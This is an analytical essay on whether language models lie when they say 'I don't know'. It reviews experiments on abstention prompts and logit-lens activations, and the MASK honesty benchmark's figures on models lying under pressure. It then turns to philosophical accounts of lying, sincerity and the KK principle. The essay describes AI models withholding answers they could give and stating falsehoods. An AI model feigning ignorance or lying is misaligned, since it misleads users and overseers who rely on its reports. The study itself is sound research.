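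If that is right, the reason a model gives for withholding an answer could differ from what triggered the refusal. A question about a crime novel might resemble a harmful request just enough to trigger a refusal, and later layers might then supply "I don't know". This is speculation, since the study compares average activations and doesn't identify any reply that went wrong this way. But a small overlap between directions would not rule it out. Itai and colleagues cite a study by Joad and colleagues (2026) in which the directions for various kinds of refusal were geometrically distinct, but steering along any of them had much the same effect.

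### Offering "Unknown" as an option

A prompt's wording can also lead models to abstain, as the effect of the instruction in the table above suggests. Ling and colleagues studied this in ten experiments, most of them on the logic problems with an added "Unknown" option. They took 500 problems, half true and half false, from each of two collections, FLD and FOLIO. FLD consists of artificial puzzles that use nonsensical facts and take 1 to 20 steps to solve, and FOLIO is in ordinary English.

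Adding "Unknown" as an option cut accuracy by 19.8 percentage points on average, and the models chose it on 34.5% of the problems. Changing the setup had little effect on how often they abstained. Labelling the options A, B and C changed the rate by at most 6.3 points, moving "Unknown" to another position by at most 4.1, raising the temperature from 0 to 2 by at most 7.4, and replacing "Unknown" with "Cerulean" or "Triangular" by at most 6.2.

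The abstentions were also systematic. When Ling and colleagues retested the problems on which the models had abstained, asking three more times, the models abstained all three times on 66.1% of them. The models abstained more on longer problems, but the rate could exceed 20% even on problems with one to three steps.

Adding "Unknown" as a fifth option to multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and other subjects cut accuracy by only 1.2 points. Ling and colleagues infer from their results that models often imitate the form of abstention without expressing uncertainty.

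The comparison between formats has a flaw, however. In the multiple-choice prompts, the researchers only added the extra option, but in the true-or-false prompts they also changed the question. They changed the FLD question from whether the hypothesis was true or false to whether it was "true, false, or undetermined given the facts".

The new question remained when "Cerulean" replaced "Unknown", so a model had three possible verdicts and three labels, and could work out by elimination that "Cerulean" meant "undetermined". In one reply, a model called it "a placeholder for uncertainty". The result doesn't show that models would use any spare word to abstain without such a question.

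"Undetermined" is also the correct answer to some logic problems. On a separate set of problems where "Unknown" was correct, the models chose it 85.1% of the time.

### How many solutions the models withheld

Most of the 19.8-point fall in accuracy could come from the loss of lucky guesses. Even a model that abstained only when it had no idea would lose accuracy, because half of its guesses on true-or-false problems would have been right. Replacing guesses with "Unknown" on 34.5% of the problems would lower its accuracy by about 17 points.

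We can check this for each model with the correction for guessing. The third column shows the estimated number of problems each model was guessing on before "Unknown" was an option.

| Model and problems | Correct without "Unknown" | Guessed (estimate) | Chose "Unknown" when offered | Correct with "Unknown" offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FLD | 78.4% | 43% | 42.4% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FLD | 61.9% | 76% | 69.4% | 23.2% |
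| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FLD | 76.5% | 47% | 38.6% | 54.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FOLIO | 87.0% | 26% | 19.4% | 75.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FOLIO | 84.2% | 32% | 22.2% | 72.0% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FOLIO | 88.0% | 24% | 15.4% | 79.2% |

In every row, the model abstained no more often than it had guessed. Ling and colleagues consider GPT-5.4-nano on FLD their clearest case against genuine uncertainty, because it abstained on more problems (69.4%) than it had previously answered correctly (61.9%). But 61.9% is not far above chance, which suggests that the model solved about 24% of the problems and guessed the rest. Abstaining on 69.4% is therefore roughly what we would want.

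A model can still abstain the right number of times but on the wrong problems. The rerun without "Unknown" was meant to detect this, and its result suggests that the models could solve about 32% of the problems they abstained on. This share ranges from about 5% to 67%, depending on the model and the problems. The lowest share came from GPT-5.4-nano on FLD, which produced about a third of all the abstentions.

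The rerun also gave the models some help. The researchers showed each model its earlier reasoning and its "Unknown", told it to pay more attention, said that the problem could be reasoned out, and had it choose between true and false. Some of the 32% may therefore be problems that the model solved only on this second attempt.

The first round gives a rough estimate without this help. The models lost 19.8 points of accuracy by abstaining on 34.5% of the problems. If offering "Unknown" didn't change their accuracy on the rest, they got about 57% of the abstained problems right when the option was absent ($19.8 / 34.5$). Similarly, 58.2% of their written reasoning traces from that round that reached a verdict on those problems reached the right one. Corrected for guessing, the 57% figure means the models could solve about 15% of the problems they abstained on, half the share that the rerun suggests.

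Even 15% is some evidence that the prompt matters, and one comparison supports Ling and colleagues more strongly. GPT-5.4-nano got 50.6% right on LogiQA, a set of four-option reasoning questions, which suggests that it was guessing on about two thirds of them. Yet it chose "Unknown" on only 5.6% of them, while it abstained on most of the FLD problems. How often it says "Unknown" clearly doesn't depend on its ability alone, although its main error here is abstaining too rarely on LogiQA.

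These figures may not carry over to the public versions of the three commercial models. Ling and colleagues used versions that a partner company hosted on its own computers, and they report that this greatly changed performance.

### Did the models have the answer when they abstained?

Ling and colleagues argue that the models often already had the answer when they replied "Unknown", and that their later layers overrode it at the last step. The researchers first looked for the answer in the reasoning the models wrote before each reply.

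A separate classifier labeled each piece of reasoning as supporting "true", "false" or neither. On the problems where the models abstained, it labeled the reasoning as supporting the correct answer in 40.6% of cases, the opposite answer in 37.4%, and neither in the rest. Ling and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that this is no better than an even split between right and wrong. We therefore can't treat the 40.6% as solutions that the models reached and then withheld.

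The paper presents two examples in detail, and neither looks like a withheld answer. In the first, the premises are that Jack is an employee or a wage earner, that all employees are wage earners, that all wage earners are human, and that Jack is either a human or a phone. The hypothesis is that Jack is a thing and an iPhone. This is false if "either … or" excludes both, because Jack must be human and so can't be a phone. GPT-5.4-nano wrote that the premises don't force Jack to be an iPhone and that he could be human without being a phone, then answered "Uncertain". Ling and colleagues count this reasoning as having reached "false", but it shows only that Jack needn't be an iPhone, not that he isn't one, so "Uncertain" fits the reasoning.

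The second example gives the model a list of nonsensical facts about an eccentric, a greenbottle and so on, and the model must decide whether Kendra is presidential. Without "Unknown" as an option, the model linked five of the facts and correctly answered "true". With that option, it found that no single fact supplied one of the steps it needed, didn't try to derive that step, and answered "Unknown". The extra option seems to have led the model to stop searching too early. This is a real fault, because the model could solve the problem, but it had not found the answer when it replied.

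They also examined the layers with a logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to the activations at earlier layers to show which tokens the model would favour if it stopped there. This can't be done with the commercial models, so they used three versions of Olmo-3-7B, an open model, with prompts that required a one-word answer. They compared how strongly each version favoured "UNKNOWN" over the two definite answers, with and without the extra option.

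The option's effect appeared mainly in the last 8 of 33 layers. In those layers, it averaged 13.9 on a logarithmic scale for the version trained on example instructions and replies, 4.7 for the base model without that training, and 0.6 for a version trained from the base model by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. Some increase is unsurprising, since only the second prompt mentions "UNKNOWN". But the large difference between the versions suggests that instruction training strengthens the effect.

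Ling and colleagues' experiment doesn't show that an answer was present and then overridden. They measured the rise of "UNKNOWN" but never read a true-or-false answer from the middle layers, although they claim in their abstract that those layers preserve it. They also compared problems on which the model abstained with problems that it got wrong even when it couldn't abstain. In the instruction-trained version, the strength of "UNKNOWN" differed by only 1.0 between the two groups. We would expect such a small difference if most of the abstained problems were also too hard for the model.

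The models' own explanations don't settle the matter either. Ling and colleagues allowed only two replies, that the problem had been too difficult or that it was objectively unanswerable, so no model could reply that it had known the answer. Nearly all the explanations called the problem unanswerable. A model that had just argued, mistakenly, that the premises don't determine an answer would be describing its reasoning accurately by giving that reply.

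There is better evidence that training can make models too ready to choose "Unknown". Besides Olmo, Ling and colleagues compared four sizes of Gemma 4, another open model, before and after instruction training. In the two smallest sizes, training raised both accuracy and abstentions. On FLD, each extra point of accuracy came with 0.8 to 1.5 extra points of abstention on problems that had a definite answer.

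Their explanation resembles the one for abstention tuning. A training example may end in "Unknown" because the problem has no answer or because it was too hard for the model. Both kinds of example reinforce the same reply, so the model may learn that "Unknown" is acceptable whenever the reasoning gets difficult. They didn't test this by changing the training data. In the two larger Gemma models, the gap in abstentions between the trained and untrained versions nearly closed, partly because the trained versions abstained less than the smaller trained models did and partly because the untrained versions abstained more.

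## What a lie requires, applied to a claim of ignorance

Showing that someone who said "I don't know" did know doesn't prove they lied, because people often say false things without lying. Philosophers disagree about what else a lie requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) starts from a traditional definition, in which a liar makes a statement to another person, believes it to be false, and intends the other person to believe it. Every part of this definition has critics. Some say the liar must know the statement is false, not just believe it is. Some add that the statement must be false, and others drop the intention to deceive.

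### Asserting ignorance

Many philosophers also hold that a lie must be an *assertion*, which means that the speaker presents something as true and is answerable for it. "I don't know" isn't always an assertion. Someone who answers an invitation with "oh, I don't know" is expressing reluctance. A student who thinks she knows the answer to an exam question may tick "don't know" because wrong answers lose marks, and nobody would accuse her of lying.

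*Straight talk* (Eriksson 2009) describes a similar student, who tells a teacher the causes of the American Civil War as the lectures presented them, although he doesn't accept that account. The philosopher Richard Moran thinks the student speaks insincerely. Eriksson replies that the question of sincerity hardly arises, because the student isn't trying to tell the teacher what he believes. A model that picks "Unknown" from a list of options may be in much the same position. Whether models assert anything at all is a further question, and for now we can suppose they do.

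A speaker can also convey ignorance without asserting it. In a story that Eriksson repeats, persecutors meet Saint Athanasius on a river and ask where the traitor Athanasius is. "Not far away", he replies, and rows on. They conclude that he doesn't know exactly where Athanasius is, but he never said so. A model could likewise answer a question about a novel with "sources differ on that" and leave the user thinking it had no answer.

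The philosopher Andreas Stokke calls it misleading, not lying, when a speaker only implies something false. According to a review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, one sign of the difference is that a speaker can cancel an implication without contradicting himself. Someone who says "Sources differ" can add "but I know who wrote it" without contradiction. He can't add that to "I don't know who wrote it," so a plain claim of ignorance can be a lie.

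### Believing that one knows

To lie by saying "I don't know who wrote *Middlemarch*", a speaker must believe that she does know. Believing that George Eliot wrote it is not enough. A quiz contestant may think Eliot is the most likely author without being at all sure. Her belief about the author is true, but she doesn't believe that she knows, so her "I don't know" is honest.

A person can also believe that he knows the answer without having an answer in mind. A man with the author's name on the tip of his tongue believes that he knows who the author is. If he says "I don't know" to end the conversation, he is saying something he believes to be false, even though he has no name in mind to hide.

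An encoded answer isn't enough to show that a model lied when it said "I don't know." A probe that finds "George Eliot" in the activations might show that the model has a belief about the novel, but not that it has a belief about its own knowledge.

Some recent philosophers hold the stricter view that a liar must *know* that what she says is false, so a speaker who lies with "I don't know" must know that she knows. Marsili's *Lying* sets out the case for this knowledge account and argues against it. Its supporters often start from the rule that we are entitled to assert only what we know. If lying is a way of cheating at assertion, and cheating means knowingly breaking the rule, then a liar knowingly breaks that rule. But Marsili points out that this shows only that a liar knows she doesn't know what she says, not that she knows it is false.

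Marsili's counterexamples use pairs of speakers whose situations seem the same to them. Pinocchio has 20 liras in a hidden pocket and tells a creditor that he doesn't have 15. His twin, who also hid 20 liras, says the same thing, unaware that some of the money has fallen through a hole. Both seem to have lied, but the twin can't know that his statement is false, because his grounds for thinking so are no longer good.

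The example also works for claims of ignorance. Two neighbours have each memorised the code to their own front door. A landlord changes one of the codes, and an hour later each neighbour tells an unwelcome caller "I don't know the code". Both think they know their code and both want to keep the caller out, but on the knowledge account only the neighbour whose code is unchanged is lying.

A defender could say that both neighbours deserve criticism because both *thought* they were lying. Marsili discusses a principle of this kind from Holguín, but it doesn't explain why the neighbours seem equally at fault, because it implies only that a person's inner duplicate also deserves some criticism, not an equal amount.

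The choice between the accounts matters more for claims of ignorance than for most lies. According to the KK principle, anyone who knows something also knows that they know it. If this were true, anyone who asserted a false "I don't know" would know it was false, so under the knowledge account no such assertion could be an honest mistake.

### When the claim happens to be true

Ben is like the earlier speaker who is certain that Dickens wrote *Middlemarch* and says "I don't know" to dodge the question. His answer happens to be true. Has he lied?

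On the traditional definition, someone who tries to deceive by saying what he believes is false has lied, even if what he says turns out to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from a story by Jean-Paul Sartre. A prisoner tries to mislead his interrogators by telling them that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, which he believes is false, but by chance the comrade is there. Eriksson disagrees with the traditional definition and holds that such a speaker is insincere and has tried to lie, but failed. Ordinary speakers seem to agree with the traditional definition. Marsili reports that early experiments gave mixed results, but that researchers in a later study attributed those results to how the question had been asked and found that people consistently called such statements lies.

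Wiegmann and Viebahn (2021), in *True lies and Moorean redundancy*, offer an argument that doesn't depend on a verdict about any single case. Suppose Ben had said, "I don't know who wrote it, and I believe that I don't know." The extra words seem redundant, so they shouldn't turn a non-lie into a lie. But Ben believes that he does know, so the second half is false, which makes the whole statement false. If lies must be false, then only the longer answer is a lie. Wiegmann and Viebahn take this as a reason to give up the falsity requirement. They acknowledge that one reviewer didn't share their intuition about such pairs. They also set aside speakers who are wrong about their own beliefs, who are some of the speakers we most need to understand here.

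If Ben lied, a model could lie in the same way by saying "I don't know" to a question it would have got wrong. Its claim of ignorance would be true, because it wouldn't know the answer. Experiments that look for correct answers behind an "I don't know" can't detect such a lie.

### Intending to deceive

A witness who fears for his life may testify falsely without expecting or wanting anyone to believe him. Many philosophers think he still lies, so they deny that a liar must intend to deceive. In a favourite example from *The Godfather Part II*, Pentangeli denies in court that he ever knew a godfather, after signing a statement that he did. Stokke thinks a liar needs only to propose that everyone treat the claim as accepted for the purposes of the conversation. *Don't be deceived* argues that such brazen denials are real assertions, partly because the speaker would have to defend them if challenged.

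Others reply that some deception remains. The reviewer of Stokke's book suggests that Pentangeli's denial might make people doubt his earlier statement.

A false "I don't know" also deceives in an unusual way. Most liars want the hearer to form a false belief about the subject, but a person who hears "I don't know who wrote it" gains a false belief only about the speaker, not about the novel. Jennifer Lackey's definition of lying fits this case because the only intent it requires is to be deceptive, which can mean concealing information. Anyone who says "I don't know" to withhold a name has that intent.

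It is hard to say whether a model that falsely says "I don't know" aims to deceive. Abstention tuning may make a model say it without giving the model any aim of hiding the answer from the user. If so, the reply isn't a lie on Lackey's definition or the traditional one, even if the model believes that it knows. It could still be a lie on Stokke's definition, if the model is putting the claim forward for others to accept.

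### Speakers with no view, and speakers who have forgotten

Clara is reading when someone asks her who wrote *Middlemarch*. She knows the answer, but she says "I don't know" without considering whether she does. She doesn't believe her statement is false, so on the belief account she hasn't lied.

Some philosophers require less for a statement to be a lie. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Thomas Carson thinks it is enough that the speaker doesn't believe the statement to be true, or believes it to be probably false. Seana Shiffrin holds that people lie when they assert without qualification something they are agnostic about. But Clara isn't agnostic in the ordinary sense, because she never considered the matter. And Carson's condition is plausible only for speakers who vouch for what they say, since a talking doll, which believes nothing, would otherwise meet it with every sentence.

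It seems better to call Clara careless. *The knowledge norm of assertion* discusses an example from the philosopher John Turri, in which Randy knows the answer to a question but guesses at random without trying to recall it. The paper finds him blameworthy because he showed no concern for whether he knew what he asserted. Clara makes the opposite mistake, denying knowledge she has, but she shows the same lack of concern. Her answer also resembles what Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, speech that is indifferent to the truth.

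Dan read the novel years ago and can't remember the author, though the initials "G. E." would remind him. He believes that he doesn't know and says so. If being able to recall the name with a hint counts as knowing it, his claim is false, but it is an honest mistake on both the belief account and the knowledge account.

The verdict changes if Dan suspects that the name would come to him in a few seconds but can't be bothered to try. Under Carson's condition, he is lying if he thinks he probably does know it. The traditional definition requires him to believe that his claim is false, and suspecting so isn't enough. This difference could matter for a model, which might have only an estimate of how likely it is to know the answer.

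### When people are wrong about their own minds

Tom saw his brother break a neighbour's window, but he has persuaded himself that it was too dark to see who did it. When the neighbour asks, Tom says "I don't know", and he would say the same to himself. Yet he hides his brother's torn glove before the neighbour notices it, which suggests that he believes he does know. Is his answer sincere?

On the standard theory, which Eriksson calls "Sincerity as Showing", a speech act is sincere if the speaker has the state of mind it expresses. Tom's answer expresses the belief that he doesn't know. He doesn't have that belief, so on this theory he is insincere.

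The theory gives odd results when people misjudge themselves. Eriksson imagines Michael, who wrongly thinks he likes cherries and says "Cherries, yummy". Michael expresses a liking he doesn't have, but it seems harsh to call him insincere. If "I don't know" expressed ignorance as directly as "yummy" expresses liking, Dan would be insincere too on this theory. It makes more sense to treat his words as a report, which expresses a belief he does have, that he doesn't know.

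On Stokke's view, sincerity depends on a speaker's conscious attitudes. Tom consciously thinks he doesn't know, so he is sincere, whatever he believes unconsciously. This view is appealing because it judges people by what we can fairly hold them responsible for.

The best objection is that it rewards people for not examining their motives. In *How to Express Implicit Attitudes*, Unnsteinsson (2023) argues that unconscious attitudes can determine both what speakers mean and whether they are sincere. He calls a belief implicit when it is ready to affect what a person does but the person isn't disposed to admit having it. In his example, a speaker firmly believes that a friend should get a golden bathtub but would be ashamed to think so. The speaker says "A golden bathtub would be nice" and thinks this is only a suggestion. The hidden belief helps explain why the speaker chose such a vague sentence,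 just as Tom's would explain why he says "I don't know" and hides the glove. But Unnsteinsson derives his result from two theories of meaning, and someone who rejects both needn't accept it.

*The trouble with being sincere* (Kahane and Chan, 2011) lists other replacements for the standard theory and argues that they also face counterexamples. We can apply each replacement to claims of ignorance.

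- The speaker must actually *express* the belief, and not merely have it. Suppose a lawyer tells a client to answer every question with "I don't know", and on one question the client really doesn't know and believes as much. He is then insincere if he is only following instructions. But that seems a strange thing to say of someone whose answer is true and matches what he thinks.
- The speaker must *believe that he has* the belief. This makes Tom sincere. It also demands a lot of self-awareness, because the speaker needs a belief about his belief about his knowledge. A small child can surely say "I don't know" sincerely without one.
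- The speaker must *assent* to what he says. Tom assents when he tells himself that it was too dark. But most people who say "I don't know" never stop to assent to anything, and we don't think them insincere.
- The speaker need only express one of these states. This clears Tom easily, and that is the trouble with it, since it lets self-deceivers off if any one of the states fits their words.

Eriksson thinks no single theory is right, because we use the word "sincere" for different purposes. For praise and blame, he recommends a demanding standard. The speaker must believe she has the state she expresses, want the hearer to believe this on the basis of what she says, and not want the hearer to draw conclusions about her mind that she thinks are wrong. She must also be properly justified. A man who has repeatedly broken a promise isn't fully sincere when he makes it again, even if he means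 it. Tom fails this standard because he has good reason to think he knows who broke the window, and Clara fails it because she never checked.

Eriksson's standard fails to distinguish carelessness from insincerity. He also doesn't say how much justification a speaker needs. If we want to know whether someone lied, and not just whether they deserve blame, the other three conditions seem more relevant.

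### A conscious attitude in a model

Nobody has established that a language model is conscious of anything, so Stokke's theory doesn't apply directly. But we could look for a state that functions as a conscious one would. For Unnsteinsson, an explicit belief is one that influences behaviour in the normal way and that the person is disposed to acknowledge sincerely. A model could have a state that affects its replies and that it reports when asked.

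The most obvious place to look for evidence is the reasoning trace that some models write. A trace that reads "This is by Eliot. The instructions say not to name authors, so I'll say I don't know" would be strong evidence of feigned ignorance, since the model treats the name as settled and plans to hide it. A trace that reads "maybe Eliot, or Gaskell?" would be evidence against it, even though it contains the right name.

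A person's silent speech is some evidence of what she believes. Gregory argues that when she sincerely asserts something, aloud or silently, she is justified in concluding that she believes it, because sincere assertion feels different from insincere assertion. We can't draw conclusions about a model's beliefs this way, because we have no reason to suppose that a sincere reasoning trace feels like anything to the model.

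Researchers can also check whether the trace influences the reply. The model computes its reply from text that includes the trace, but the trace may not affect it. Researchers could delete or change the sentence about Eliot and see whether the model still says "I don't know". If it does, the sentence probably wasn't guiding the reply. However, many models reply without writing a trace, or their developers don't show it.

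### How MASK scores an "I don't know"

Another approach is to ask the model about the same thing when it has no reason to hide anything. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) does this for lies in general. Its 1,500 test cases each concern a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. In each case, one prompt gives the model a reason to misstate the fact, for instance in a press statement. Other prompts ask about the fact neutrally three times, and add two indirect questions if it is a yes-or-no matter. If the neutral answers agree, the benchmark treats them as the model's belief.

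Another language model then extracts the value each reply gives for the fact, and a program compares the values. If the model's statement under pressure differs from its belief, the method counts the statement as a lie. On 150 examples that researchers labelled by hand, their verdicts agreed with the automatic ones 86.4% of the time. The method follows the belief account and doesn't require the statement to be false. Ren and colleagues don't check for an intention to deceive, but they designed the scenarios so that a false statement would plausibly mislead someone.

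"I don't know" gives no value for the poverty rate, so MASK's rules would count it as an evasion if the model said it under pressure. In reply to the neutral questions, it would suggest that the model has no belief. Ren and colleagues record these two cases separately and count neither as a lie. Their honesty score is one minus the share of lies, so an evasion raises it as much as an honest answer does.

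The effect is large. The last three columns below are calculated from Ren and colleagues' figures.

| Model | Honest | Lied | Neither | Honesty score | Lies as a share of honest answers and lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 73.4% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.6% | 28.0% | 50.4% | 72.0% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33.7% | 55.5% | 67% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 86.9% | 49% |

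Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B have almost the same honesty score, but Llama lied in more than half of the cases where it was either honest or lying. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, has the best honesty score in the study because it was rarely either honest or lying. Ren and colleagues found that models trained with more computing power tended to have lower honesty scores. When they left out the cases where a model had no belief, the link weakened but didn't disappear.

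We can't tell how many of the "neither" cases were false claims of ignorance, because they also include refusals, vague replies and cases where the model had no consistent belief. Ren and colleagues say that they measure explicit falsehoods and not the withholding of true information, which is a sensible reason to leave out refusals. But a model that knows the poverty rate and says "I don't know" states an explicit falsehood about its own knowledge, and MASK tests only for falsehoods about the poverty rate.

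A version of MASK for claims of ignorance would need cases about the model's own knowledge. Researchers would use neutral questions to ask the model whether it knows who wrote a certain novel, and a pressure prompt to give it a reason to say that it doesn't. Ren and colleagues came close to this in another experiment, where they asked GPT-4o about its earlier replies in a way meant to remove the pressure to lie. Excluding evasions, its answers about whether it had lied matched their labels 83.6% of the time. Asking the same follow-up question after each "I don't know" would show how often a model takes back a claim of ignorance, though the result would be only as reliable as the model's view of what it knows.

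## Whether knowing an answer means knowing that one knows it

In an example the philosopher Colin Radford published in 1966, a student called Jean is certain that he knows no English history. When someone asks him for dates, such as the year Queen Elizabeth I died, he feels as if he is guessing, but many of his answers are right. Surprised, he concludes that he does know some. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2011), in *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*, call this case the best-known attempt to show that someone can know a fact without believing it.

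Jean also seems to make a false claim of ignorance without lying. If he knew the date, he was wrong to say that he knew no history, but he meant it. Philosophers have disputed both parts of that description. Some deny that Jean knew the date, and others hold that anyone who knows a fact also knows, or could at least find out, that they know it.

### Did Jean know the date?

Chance alone can't explain Jean's results. Someone who picked years at random from the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries would get one date right, such as Elizabeth's death in 1603, once in 200 tries, and three dates right about once in eight million. Radford's explanation is that Jean once learned the dates and still remembers them. Rose and Schaffer (2012) quote Radford's later slogan, "He remembers, so he knows," in *Knowledge Entails Dispositional Belief*. In the version Williamson (2013) describes in *Very Improbable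 Knowing*, the examinee has completely forgotten that he ever had the lessons.

Jean's correct answers may still involve some luck. He gets many of the dates right, though presumably not all, and the right ones feel no different to him from the wrong ones. If he had to bet on 1603, he would be taking a chance, even though the date came from his lessons. A defender of Radford can accept this and reply that Jean merely can't tell which things he knows. That reply works only if people can know something without being able to tell that they know it, which Radford's opponents may not grant.

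Another objection is that Jean has only retained the information, as a man might have a forgotten date written in an old school diary without knowing it. But Jean doesn't look anything up. His memory supplies the answer as soon as he tries to give one. We can't say the same of information that only a probe can read.

The debate in the 1960s and 1970s ended in stalemate. Rose and Schaffer list several philosophers who argued that the examinee can't know the date because he doesn't believe it. David Armstrong thought the case was too unclear to test a theory against. Radford eventually replied that perhaps it was clear. Williamson points out that anyone who ties knowledge closely to the knower's perspective can deny that the examinee knows.

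### What ordinary people say

Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel put a similar story to people on a university campus in Wisconsin. Kate has memorised the date of Elizabeth's death and recited it to a friend a few hours before an exam. When she reaches the question, the teacher announces that one minute is left. She panics, can't recall the date, and writes "1603", thinking she is guessing. Of 30 people asked whether Kate knew that Elizabeth died in 1603, 87% said yes. Only 37% of another 30 said that she believed it.

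Rose and Schaffer asked the same people both questions, and 18 out of 35 said that Kate knew the date but didn't believe it. Rose and Schaffer argue, however, that the word "believe" misled these participants. A sleeping person believes that 7 + 5 = 12 without thinking about it, and in that sense Kate believes that Elizabeth died in 1603. Her panic stops the belief from showing, as careful packing stops a fragile glass from breaking.

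When Rose and Schaffer asked whether Kate still believed the date "in the sense that she still held the information in her mind", the result reversed. Of 46 people, 28 said that she both knew and believed it, and only 9 that she knew it without believing it. People could nearly infer the answer from the wording, since the story makes it fairly clear that Kate has the date in her memory. But Rose and Schaffer got a similar result more subtly, by adding a classmate who sleeps through the exam and asking first whether he believed the date. In that version, 25 out of 53 people said that Kate both knew and believed it, and 10 that she only knew it.

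The Kate experiments therefore don't show that knowledge can exist without any kind of belief. In the blog post *problematizing b condition on knowledge*, Schwitzgebel (2013) argues that even the critical follow-up studies help make the belief requirement look problematic. This seems fair, because defenders of the requirement now have to specify which kind of belief they mean.

Another of Rose and Schaffer's results bears more directly on claims of ignorance. They asked one group whether Kate *actually* knew the date, and 20 of 32 said yes. They asked another group whether Kate *thought* she knew it, and 14 of 33 said yes. So people may be willing to say that someone knows a fact even if she doesn't think she knows it. But the groups were small enough that the gap could be due to chance, and no one answered both questions.

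Kate is also an easier case than Jean. She learned the date recently, expected to remember it, and will probably recall it once she calms down. Jean doesn't think he has anything to recall. Neither study asked people about someone in his position.

### From the KK principle to lying

Let $p$ be the right answer to a question, for instance that George Eliot wrote *Middlemarch*, and let $Kp$ mean that the speaker knows $p$. A speaker who asserts "I don't know" asserts $\neg Kp$ (it is not the case that I know $p$). To know that this is false, she has to know that she knows $p$, which we can write as $KKp$. According to the KK principle, anyone who knows $p$ meets that condition. If knowledge also entails belief, we get

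$$Kp \;\Rightarrow\; KKp \;\Rightarrow\; BKp,$$

where $BKp$ means that the speaker believes that she knows $p$. The first arrow is the KK principle, and it gives us what the knowledge account of lying requires, that the speaker know her statement is false. The second gives us what the belief account requires.

If both implications hold, nobody who knows an answer can sincerely deny knowing it. It would follow that if Jean knew the date, he believed that he knew it even while saying that he knew no English history, which is very implausible. Anyone who accepts the KK principle in this form should say that Jean didn't know the date.

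In *Transparency and the KK Principle*, Das and Salow prefer a weaker form of the principle, on which someone who knows $p$ is *in a position to know* that she knows it, even if she has formed no belief about whether she knows it. This version is more plausible, but it no longer implies that a false claim of ignorance meets either account's condition for a lie. Clara, who answered without thinking, could have known that her statement was false, but she never formed that belief.

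If the KK principle instead fails in both forms, speakers can deny their own knowledge in good faith, but it doesn't follow that any particular speaker did. Suppose a speaker believes that she knows the answer, but her grounds are too weak for her to *know* that she knows it. If she says "I don't know", then, like the neighbour whose door code had changed, she is lying on the belief account but not on the knowledge account.

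### Williamson's margin for error

If the weaker KK principle is true, knowledge is what philosophers call a luminous state, one a person can always know she is in. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle* notes powerful arguments against other mental states being luminous. Williamson's argument against the KK principle concerns Mr Magoo, a short-sighted man who judges the heights of trees from a distance. It doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of Jean.

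In Das and Salow's version, Magoo's judgments have a 5-inch margin of error, so if he judges that a tree is at least a certain height, he could easily have judged the same of a tree up to 5 inches shorter. The argument also assumes that knowledge must be *safe*, meaning that someone knows something only if he couldn't easily have believed it falsely.

Magoo looks at a tree that is 100 inches tall. He can know that it is at least 95 inches tall, because any tree he could easily have judged in the same way is at least that tall. But he can't know that it is at least 98 inches tall, because he could easily have believed that about a 95-inch tree.

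But he doesn't know that he knows it is at least 95 inches tall. He could easily have been looking at a 98-inch tree and still believed that he knew this. That belief would have been false, because he could have known only that the 98-inch tree was at least 93 inches tall. Since his actual belief that he knows could easily have been false, it is unsafe and so isn't knowledge.

Magoo can know that a tree of height $T$ is at least $T - 5$ inches tall. Each further layer of knowledge lowers that minimum by another 5 inches, so he can know that he knows the tree is at least $T - 10$ inches tall. With the 100-inch tree, he knows that he knows it is at least 90 inches tall.

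Williamson also shows that someone can know something even when it is unlikely, on his own evidence, that he knows it. Suppose a watchman sees a light across a dark yard. The light may be on the left, in the middle or on the right, and he can't distinguish neighbouring positions. It is in fact on the left, so he knows it isn't on the right. But for all he can tell, it is in the middle, and if it were, he couldn't rule out the right. If left and middle are equally likely on his evidence, there is only a 50% chance, on that evidence, that he knows the light isn't on the right.

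The probability can go much lower. Suppose there are 99 middle positions, and the watchman can't distinguish any of them from each other or from either end. He then has 100 possibilities open to him, and only one of them is a case in which he knows that the light isn't on the right. On his evidence, it is 99% likely that he doesn't know this, even though he does. If he says "I don't know whether it's on the right", his statement is false, but his evidence strongly supports it.

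These examples depend on things that could easily have been different. Mahtani (2008) argues in *Williamson on inexact knowledge* that Williamson's case for a margin for error fails when the quantity in question is the same in all close cases. Magoo could easily have faced a shorter tree, but *Middlemarch* could not easily have had a different author. For a question about authorship, a critic of the KK principle would need to apply the margin to something else, perhaps to how easily the speaker could have come up with a different name.

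### Looking at the world to find out what one knows

Das and Salow defend the KK principle by asking how people find out what they know. Someone packing for a holiday wonders whether to take her address book. She runs through her friends' addresses, finds that she can state each one, and concludes that she knows them all. She does this by thinking about where her friends live, not by examining her own mind. Philosophers call an attitude *transparent* if people can learn that they have it in this way.

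Das and Salow state the method as a rule from the philosopher Alex Byrne: if $p$, believe that you know $p$. To *follow* this rule, in their sense, someone must start from a $p$ that she knows. She therefore can't go wrong in concluding that she knows it, even though there are many truths she doesn't know. By contrast, someone who follows the rule "if the doorbell rings, believe that someone is at the door" can know that the bell rang and still go wrong, because the wiring may be faulty.

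Someone who is wrong about $p$, or right by luck, can only *try* to follow the rule, and may end up with a false belief about her knowledge, as Magoo would with the 98-inch tree. Das and Salow argue that this possible mistake doesn't make his actual belief about the 100-inch tree unsafe, because he forms that belief by reasoning from something he knows. They count reasoning from something he doesn't know, as he would with the 98-inch tree, as a different basis for belief.

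Das and Salow use an example of ordinary deduction to justify setting the mistake aside, even though Magoo couldn't tell the two situations apart. A woman sees a sheep in a field and infers that there is a sheep or a cow there. Had the sheep escaped a moment earlier, someone would have told her, falsely, that it was in the field, and she would have drawn the same conclusion. We still think the woman who sees the sheep knows that there is a sheep or a cow in the field. Das and Salow conclude that we should count only inferences from known premises when we ask whether an inferred belief is safe, and they apply the same standard to Magoo.

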